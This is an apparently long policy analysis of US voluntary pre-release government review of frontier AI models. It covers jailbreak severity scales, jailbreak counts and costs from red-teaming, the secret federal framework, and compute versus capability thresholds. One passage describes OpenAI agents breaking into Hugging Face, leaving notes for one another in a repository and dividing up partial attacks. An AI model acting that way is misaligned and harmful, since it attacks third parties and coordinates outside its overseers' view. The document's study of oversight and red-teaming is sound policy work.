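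The calculation assumes that the developer announces a release date before the review ends. A company that could release its model as soon as the reviewers finished would care mainly about the average length of a review. Developers could therefore solve part of the problem themselves by not committing to a release date so early. The example also assumes that the two reviews are equally good, but a fixed time limit can make a review worse, as when SecureBio had to cut back its testing of Astra.

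OpenAI objected to the preview because the company had to plan for the possibility of a much longer one, even though it turned out to be short.

### Early submission and equal treatment

A predictable review also gives developers a reason to submit their models early. Government testers then have more time, and developers can fix problems before launch. But if an early submission might start a review with no end date, a developer may wait until the model is nearly finished and then press for a quick answer.

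It also matters whether officials stand by their answer. After what happened to Fable 5, which the government had helped test before launch, another developer could reasonably conclude that submitting a model early offers little protection.

So far this has not stopped companies from taking part. OpenAI submitted Astra, and Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Fear of an export control order may be enough to make a developer submit a model, but it is a poor way to get the developer to volunteer a weakness that only its own staff know about, which is probably the information the government needs most.

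Equal treatment matters because attackers can choose among models. In July the security research non-profit FAR.AI tried the same 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity or biology. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it found 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,200.

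The two models the government had restricted in June had the strongest safeguards of the four. This does not prove that the government treated the companies unfairly, because officials were worried about what the models could do as well as how easily people could misuse them, and FAR.AI published its results after Anthropic had improved Fable's safeguards. But a developer that had spent heavily on safeguards could fairly ask why its competitors did not face the same questions. If the government published its criteria, the developer could find the reason there, or at least dispute specific criteria.

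Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. Google had an interest in saying so, but counting jailbreaks does give a minor one the same weight as a catastrophic one.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Security teams rate the severity of ordinary software flaws with a shared standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). No similar standard existed for jailbreaks when the Fable dispute began. Developers and officials could agree about what a jailbreak did and still disagree about whether it justified taking a model offline. A source familiar with the situation told Axios that a framework for rating jailbreaks might have averted the export controls.

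In early July Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, which it calls Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
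- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find out about the technique.

The assessors add the scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

This rule would have decided the Fable case if both sides had accepted Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same things, which would put the capability gain at or near zero. Anthropic wrote the scale after that dispute, so it is unsurprising that the scale rates its own jailbreak favorably. But the principle is sensible, and CNAS had reached something similar a few days before Anthropic first outlined its proposal. In the CNAS version, assessors would look at how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it survives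 long conversations and tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could reproduce it. Abilities already available elsewhere count as low severity.

CNAS also proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. These tests might have helped more than the score. If government testers had run Anthropic's comparison before the ultimatum, the two sides could at least have argued about the same results.

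In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Assessors score each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on capability gain, the scope of that capability, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model is about as useful for cyberattacks as one without safeguards. A 3 for scope means the jailbreak works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding flaws and writing malicious software.

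The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum intends to try version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and refine it.

Under both industry scales, a jailbreak's rating depends on what other tools are available to attackers at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. A developer can therefore understand the rating method without knowing what rating a jailbreak will have a year later. Ratings of jailbreaks in better-protected models could also fall if a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, because attackers would then have another tool.

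The source who spoke to Axios may have been too hopeful, because a scale would have left part of the Fable dispute unresolved. Lutnick's letter also cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a jailbreak score contains no information about who a company's customers are.

Even for jailbreaks, a score makes the review process predictable only if the government says what it will do at each level. CNAS recommends matching the response to the risk, from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access, but it does not assign responses to particular scores. A government could, for example, give a developer two weeks to fix a medium-rated jailbreak and suspend public access only for a critical one. Without such a commitment, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could agree that a jailbreak is "medium" and still disagree about whether that is serious enough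 to suspend public access.

### Fixed rules and official discretion

If developers know exactly how the government will test a model, they can train the model to pass. A model might learn to refuse every request on a published list and still help with a slightly different one. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard for safeguards based on attacks that are already public, and warns that meeting the standard does not make a model secure.

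A government can publish its criteria and still keep the test questions secret, as examination boards do. Gray Swan takes roughly this approach with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, publishing its methods and results but keeping individual test items private so that they stay out of training data. The White House has kept its whole framework unpublished, which keeps the criteria secret along with the questions.

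Secret questions make a failed test harder to appeal, because a developer cannot easily show that a question it has never seen was faulty. Somebody independent of both sides would need to review the questions when a developer disputes a result.

Large developers may also write rules that suit themselves. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* says Anthropic is bidding to write rules that the whole industry may have to follow. Anthropic can afford to promise round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports and staff to work alongside government testers. If those became requirements, a small company might struggle to meet them.

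This is a good reason to watch who drafts the rules, but leaving everything to officials favours large companies at least as much. Anthropic spent ten weeks working with several departments and security agencies on the approach behind the June order. A newcomer without those contacts would be better off with published rules, provided the requirements depended on how dangerous its model was.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can write rules for dangers they have not thought of. According to CNAS, attackers had spent more than 1,700 hours on one of Anthropic's defences by January 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak. The next month UK AISI developed a stronger method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. If a government had fixed its tests in January, they would have been outdated by spring.

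Developers recognise this problem when they write their own plans. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* mentions Shah's view that laboratories want serious plans but are wary of committing too rigidly in advance. Anthropic's jailbreak scale also allows for surprises. Assessors may raise a rating above the calculated level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. A developer would therefore know the minimum rating in advance but could not be certain whether assessors would raise it.

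A government could handle emergencies in a similar way. The ordinary review would have a deadline and published criteria, and a separate rule would let a named official restrict a model immediately if something unexpected happened. The rule could require the official to give the developer written evidence, and the restriction could expire after a week or two unless a more senior official renewed it. Under such a rule, officials could still have acted on the day they discussed Amazon's findings, but Anthropic would have known what they thought was wrong, who could change the decision and when it would next be reviewed.

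Much would depend on what counted as an emergency. Lutnick relied on an "unacceptable risk", a phrase that could apply to almost any powerful model. If officials could invoke the emergency rule for every narrow jailbreak, developers would again have to plan for the worst case, whatever the deadline for an ordinary review.

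## How the voluntary federal review works

The United States has a process for reviewing frontier models before release, but no law requires developers to use it. Its public part is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a more detailed framework. They met the 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists' unnamed sources. CAISI also tests models under its own agreements with five developers, the earliest of which predate the order by almost two years.

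On paper, the NSA decides whether a model is covered, the developer hands it over, and officials test it. Selected "trusted partners" then get access before the developer releases the model to the public.

### Designation

The order tells the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording is somewhat unclear about whether the director sets the threshold, rules on each model, or does both. The law firm Cooley, in its summary *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), interprets it to mean that the director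 designates the models.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Ropes & Gray, points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST, CAISI's parent. NIST routinely publishes draft standards and asks for comments, while the NSA does most of its work in secret. The order does not mention CAISI, and it only requires the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to be available for consultation while the other agencies design the system. A draft in May left out even that role, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

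The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen and was mediocre at hacking would not reach the order's threshold. The unpublished framework may be broader. Axios reported on 4 August that it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, though officials told companies they might add them later.

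Under the order, the framework should let a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. This could be the most useful part of the system for planning, because the developer could get an answer months before launch. But the order sets no deadline for the answer, and it leaves officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), both the benchmark and the threshold are classified. A company could therefore learn that its current model is covered without learning by how much, and would have to ask again about the next one. In September, a source described the working definition to Axios as the government telling developers that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

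### Submission and the 30 days

Once a model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The order places this period before the date on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". BGR's summary matches the order, but JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) places the period before release to the public, and Breaking Defense (2026) places it before "publication".

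If a developer hands over a model on 1 March and the government keeps it for the full 30 days, the public could have it on 31 March under JURIST's reading, but only the trusted partners could have it then under the order's wording. If the partners worked with it for four weeks, the public would get it on 28 April. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A developer that expects a partner stage should also allow time for that, and the order sets no maximum length for it.

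The framework may count the days differently. Most press accounts give the period as 30 days before "release", which could be loose wording or a change from the order, and nobody outside the process can check because the framework is unpublished.

Some in the industry had wanted 14 days instead of 30, according to BGR. The number limits how long officials have access to the model. The order does not require them to finish their tests in that time or to give the developer a result. If officials kept the model for 45 days, the developer could only release it anyway or wait, and could not sue, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

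At the August briefing, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. The government should then be testing roughly what the public will use, which avoids the problem METR had when it tested an earlier version of Mythos 5.2. But late submission leaves less time to fix anything serious. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, so it may be sending early versions under its own commitments and a nearly finished version under the framework.

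### Access and testing

Giving the government a copy of an unreleased model creates another place to steal it from, so the order requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider threats. According to Axios' sources, the framework requires officials to store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them.

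Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but did not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, the limit would apply to internal deployment, a company's own use of a model before releasing it. Outsiders see very little of this stage, and one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. But the order calls for insider protections when the government gets access, so Axios may instead have meant officials.

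If the limit applies to developers, its strictness matters because engineers often work on safeguards right up to release, as OpenAI did with Astra, and they need the model to do it. A ban on ordinary internal use would allow this work, but a general ban would stop a developer from fixing problems while government testers were finding them.

Axios' sources said various administration officials, rather than a single office, would review the models. The sources did not say which officials, or how the group would settle disagreements. In September, sources told Axios that companies still did not know who would have access to the models or review them.

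The testing that CAISI does under its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI is better documented. The agreements have four main features:

- CAISI can test models both before and after release.
- Developers can supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.
- Testing can take place in classified settings, where officials can use secret information about weapons or hacking that they could not show to a company.
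- Specialists from other agencies can take part through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce that CAISI convenes.

Unlike the order, which covers only access before release, the agreements also cover access afterward. This matters because testers often learn more about a model once many people are using it. Amazon, for example, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards after launch.

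It is unclear how the two arrangements fit together. CAISI could run the framework's tests, contribute some of them, or test separately while the NSA runs its own benchmark. A developer with a CAISI agreement may therefore have to support two groups of government testers working on the same model in the same month. The two groups could also reach different conclusions, and the order has no rule for which takes precedence.

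### Findings and release

The order does not require officials to write a report on each model. They can share assessments with developers and researchers, and they decide how much to share and when. Government findings did reach the companies in June, since Altman credited officials' concerns with many changes to GPT-5.6, but the next developer has no assurance of similar feedback.

The public sees even less. In June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, citing national security, and sent the results to internal government channels, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Axios reported after the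 Hugging Face break-in that the framework also lacks a process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models.

After the government has had access to the model, the developer and officials choose the trusted partners together. The order's stated purpose for this stage is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order also directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. In August it was unclear which partners would qualify, or whether foreign governments could, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not respond.

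The order sets no pass mark and gives no one the power to approve or reject a model, so it leaves the release decision to the developer. Officials who dislike what they find can ask for changes or a slower release, or use another legal power, as Lutnick did with export controls. The order mainly provides early access, giving the government and selected defenders time with a powerful model before attackers get it.

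### Whether the framework is public, and whether anyone uses it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and a White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete. On 4 August officials presented the finished document to a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia, but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. According to Axios, the companies have essentially been working from memory since then.

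The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and on 1 September it sued four agencies and White House offices to get it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) adds that the suit also seeks the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the process. On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

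The government had to describe each record it withheld, so outsiders now know that the framework is titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is dated 31 July and is seven pages long. That is short for a document that has to cover designation, access, security, intellectual property and trusted partners.

The government is withholding the framework under three FOIA exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged or internal government discussions. The claim of classification is a little surprising, because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In August the White House official had defended the secrecy by telling Axios that the government does not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. The exemption for internal discussions also fits poorly, because the framework is a finished document that officials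 showed to several companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who filed his own request, told the Daily Signal that final decisions like this one are "textbook public records". A court may still accept one exemption for some passages and reject another.

There is less evidence about whether anyone uses the framework. Protect Democracy alleges in its September court filing, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), that new frontier models "are moving through the secret review process now". Altman has confirmed that OpenAI submitted Astra to the government. Neither statement shows that officials followed the steps in the August document, such as logged storage or the limits on employees. On 9 September the White House was still working with companies "on the implementation of the framework".

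The administration has been more open about a separate voluntary accord on companies' internal controls, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to aim for a board-level review of their compliance by 31 January 2027. The White House published those dates itself but has given no comparable dates for putting the pre-release framework into practice.

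### How much a developer can know in advance

The federal system gives developers the most procedural certainty about time and the least about criteria and outcomes.

| Question | What a developer can know beforehand | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Closed models with advanced cyber capabilities, above a secret threshold. A developer can ask about its own model. | Partial |
| Who reviews them? | The NSA's director decides on coverage. Several unnamed officials reportedly carry out the review. | Partial |
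| Against what criteria? | The benchmark is classified, and officials choose what to share. | Low |
| For how long? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model. The partner stage has no fixed length. | Partial |
| With what outcomes? | The order lists none, apart from a joint choice of partners. | Low |

This is an improvement on June, when the agencies had not yet written a framework. A developer now knows where to start and has a limit for one stage. But it still cannot promise a launch date with much confidence, because it does not know what would satisfy the reviewers or what they would do if dissatisfied. The order also has no procedure for a retest or an appeal.

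Even the companies that saw the framework did not get clear answers. In September, Axios' sources were still asking how to engage the government, who would review their models and which models the framework covered. Some in the industry had already complained to the Daily Signal that the August briefing gave little guidance, while others replied that the framework would change as the technology develops. Publishing the text would help companies that were not invited to the briefing, but it might mainly show them how much officials have left undecided.

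### The case for secrecy

A secret benchmark is harder to cheat, because developers who have never seen its hacking tasks cannot train a model to fail them and stay below the threshold. Publishing the tasks might also reveal which targets and methods worry the NSA.

Test results need protection for a similar reason. Semafor's technology column argues that the framework's real use is to give the US government a head start on new models, which could be valuable for both cyber attack and defence. If officials learn in March that a model coming out in May can break into a common type of router, they have good reason not to publish the finding until the manufacturer fixes the flaw.

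The column also suggests that there is little to hide yet. It compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and better engineering to become safe, and notes that few people expect any test to certify a model as safe. Officials may reasonably want room to revise their rules in such an immature field. Defenders of the secrecy made a similar point to the Daily Signal, calling the framework an evolving document.

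### The case for publishing the framework

More than 25 organisations, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security or confidentiality, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly so that Congress could use them to write its own rules.

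Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but there is "no good reason to hide how the program works". The order makes nearly the same distinction, since it classifies the benchmarking but does not require secrecy about the rest. Developers would learn a great deal from knowing which office receives a model, how long each stage lasts and which official can end a review, while attackers would learn very little. Naming the trusted partners is riskier, because thieves could use a public list to decide where to look for an unreleased model. Officials could withhold the names and still publish how they choose the partners.

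The White House could publish the framework as a draft, as the Frontier Model Forum did with its jailbreak ratings, so the claim that the framework keeps changing does not justify much secrecy either.

Outsiders also cannot check whether officials apply their rules fairly. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not know the criteria, the trusted partners or even the companies invited to take part. If the government delayed one company's model and let a competitor's through, outsiders could not tell whether the delayed model was more dangerous or the government was favouring the competitor.

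Secrecy probably favours the largest companies, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The immediate harm to them may be small, because many companies with less advanced systems would not be covered anyway. But a developer approaching the frontier for the first time would have to plan its security, staffing and launch around rules that its competitors had read and helped to edit. Nolan reports that smaller laboratories also worry customers might come to prefer models that look "government-approved".

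### Whether developers can refuse

Legally, a developer can refuse to submit a model. Section 3 of the order, which sets up the review, also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot use Section 3 as the basis for a licence, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. Lutnick's June order against Anthropic, for example, relied on export control law. The provision is narrower than a ban on mandatory licensing, though people often describe it as one.

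Breaking Defense argues that a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's part of the review, because the order directs the agency to run its benchmark whether or not the developer takes part. This is true of released models, which the NSA can test like any other customer. To get access to an unreleased model, the NSA would need the developer's help or some other legal power.

Refusing a review could still hurt a company. A source told Axios, for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". American developers have seen what can happen to a company that loses the government's favor. The Pentagon, for example, labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge has since found that this was unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*,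 an Electronic Frontier Foundation article published by Homeland Security News Wire. The foundation had supported Anthropic in court. The ruling gives companies some protection against punishment for their views, but it concerned a contract dispute. A company that declined a model review would have to show that any later restriction was a punishment and not a response to a real danger, and it might lose months of sales before a judge decided.

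Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The evidence can't establish that, because no developer is publicly known to have refused a review under the framework, and companies have their own reasons to take part. People with classified knowledge assess their models, and companies may avoid an unpleasant surprise after launch. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for a regular federal process. Companies that take part willingly can still fear the consequences of refusing.

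The pressure falls mainly on the few American companies with closed models at the frontier, which sell to the government, need its goodwill on exports and cannot easily release a model without officials noticing. The voluntary design gives these companies less recourse than a licensing law, which would normally require officials to give reasons for a refusal and let the company challenge it. Under the order, officials never formally refuse anything, so a developer that delays its model at their request has no decision to appeal.

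## Whether model size or capability should trigger a review

The federal review depends on what a model can do, because the NSA compares its hacking ability with a secret threshold. Most earlier rules were compute thresholds, which cover a model once its training has used a set number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

### Why regulators started with compute

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties.

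Regulators chose compute mainly because it gives them an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). A developer decides how large a model to build and how much data to use before training starts, so it can work out the total compute without running any tests. A regulator can check that total against the number of chips the developer used and how long they ran. Training runs large enough to trigger a review also cost millions of dollars, so universities and most start-ups are left out without needing a special exemption.

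The usual approximation for a language model is:

C = 6ND

C is the number of training operations, N is the number of active parameters (the learned numbers the model uses for any one token), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each active parameter and token, the computer does about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, for a total of about six.

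A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just under the EU's threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over it. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, which the model would reach at about 167 trillion tokens.

The formula counts only active parameters, which can be far fewer than a model's total. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 30 billion of them for each token. By this formula, training it on roughly 15 trillion tokens took about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, around a quarter of the EU's threshold.

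### What a compute count leaves out

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates, based on models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched in two years with 1.25 × 10^25, far below the American threshold. But the paper's range for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed could fall over two years by a factor of anywhere from about 3 to nearly 30.

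GPT-5 showed how quickly a new training method can make training compute a less reliable guide to capability. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and it probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet it was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding.

The reason is how OpenAI divided the training between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In post-training, the developer prepares the model for use, increasingly with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and the training strengthens whatever worked. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then let them reach the same performance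 with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same result. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that depends on the test.

Unlike the simple formula, California's law counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. But the total does not measure how much more each of those operations improves the model than an operation in initial training does.

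A compute threshold can also cover the wrong models. Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch has estimated elsewhere that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If so, these models used less than 6 × 10^25, and a trigger at 10^26 would have missed them. Meta's much larger Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly outperform them. GPT-4.5 was also large, but Josh You of Epoch believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

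Compute may become a better guide again. Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5, because developers could not keep expanding post-training so quickly without it becoming a large part of total compute.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, giving it some of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Epoch asks whether the small model's compute total should include the compute used to train the larger one. If it should, a start-up that distils a competitor's model would have to report a number that only the competitor knows.

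Users and developers can also make a finished model more capable without training it further. They can let it reason for longer, run many copies at once, or give it tools such as a web browser or a program that scans for software flaws. Nolan summarises an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents had struggled with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in a software repository, which they eventually used to share partial attacks and divide up the work. None of this would have changed the model's training total.

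### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold triggers a review once tests show that a model can do something specified, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Capability is closer than size to what regulators worry about. Whether a model needed a cybersecurity review would depend on how good it was at hacking, whatever its size.

The main drawback of a capability threshold is that a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it has trained and tested it. Suppose the threshold is solving half of a set of hacking tasks. A snapshot from March solves 40%, and the finished model solves 55% in June. If the developer has promised customers a launch in early July, it now has to fit in a government review of up to 30 days. Asking the government about the March snapshot, as the order allows, would not have told the developer whether the finished model would be covered.

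The result also depends on how the testers run the tests. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

On a set of similar tasks, this model would fall well short of a 50% threshold with one attempt per task and pass it easily with ten. A usable rule therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the tools, the reasoning effort and whether the safeguards are on. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a review by testing its model less thoroughly.

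Regulators also have to decide whether the threshold should rise as models improve. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the "frontier" benchmark rises with the best models. Under a moving threshold, a model released in March could need a review while an equally dangerous one released in September would not, because better models had come out in between. A fixed threshold avoids this but covers more models every year, eventually including cheap ones. In R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Simon Mattias Koser of the AI start-up Tzafon noted that small models could not yet find security flaws on their own. If they become able to, a fixed cyber threshold would subject many more developers to review.

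The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a classified threshold lets the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public. A developer's new model could then be subject to review even though it is no better at hacking than the last one.

### Combining compute, tests and revenue

A regulator could use compute to decide which models to test and use the tests to decide which ones need a full review. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes compute as an "initial filter" of this kind. A developer planning a training run above 10^25 operations would know from the start that it had to run a standard set of tests. It would not know whether a full review would follow, but it could set aside time for one.

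A compute threshold can miss a capable model that was trained with less compute. The EU therefore lets the European Commission designate models below 10^25 floating-point operations on other grounds. This covers some of the models that the threshold misses, but it removes some of the certainty that a fixed threshold was meant to give developers.

A public screen can also work alongside secret tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares this with export controls, under which the government has long published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests a public screen for AI, based on compute or capability, that officials would update. It would give attackers little help and answer a question developers have been asking since June.

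Some proposals also consider the size of the company. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill from June, would place its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, writes that this would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The draft's safety rules later became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements also vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). However, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that its obligations depend on what a system can do.

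Revenue is easy to check, and a company knows roughly when it will pass $500 million. An exemption below that threshold spares a young company the cost of audits and reports that Google can easily afford. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger, because a well-funded laboratory could train a powerful model before it had sold anything. The June draft would exempt such a laboratory from the main duties. Revenue is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether anyone should test a company's model for dangerous abilities, though it is a reasonable one for deciding how much paperwork the company must do.

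The simplest trigger is a list of companies. The White House accord on internal controls applies to the companies that signed it, which CNA lists as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each of them knows it is covered, but a new competitor would not be covered until it agreed to sign.

### When a new version needs another review

Reviewing every new version in full would take testers a great deal of time. The simplest rule for choosing which versions to review would again be a compute threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This matters to companies such as Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight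 AI War* (Uren, 2026).

A third is a high threshold. In Epoch's example, post-training that used 1% as much compute as the original pre-training was equivalent to a tenfold saving in compute. Reinforcement learning could therefore make a model considerably better at hacking without coming near that threshold.

Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy called for a new assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model Anthropic had fully assessed, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute adjusts the raw amount of training compute for better methods, so a model trained with twice the compute and a method twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. The idea is sound, but only the developer has the information needed to estimate how much more efficient a new method is.

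A developer could avoid that estimate by running a short, standard set of tests on every version and sending the model for a full review if its score rose by more than a published margin. The developer should compare each score with that of the last version that had a full review. If it compared each version only with the one before, and the margin were five points, it could release five updates that each gained four points and improve the model by 20 points without a full review.

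Some changes matter even if a model's capability score stays the same. When OpenAI introduced always-on agents that run on Astra, it gave the same model more chances to act without supervision. GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks weakened during development, which a capability test would not have shown. A good rule would therefore also cover new tools, greater autonomy and weaker safeguards. Developers would know about most of these changes well before launch, so they could still usually predict whether a review would be required.

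### Open-weight models and smaller developers

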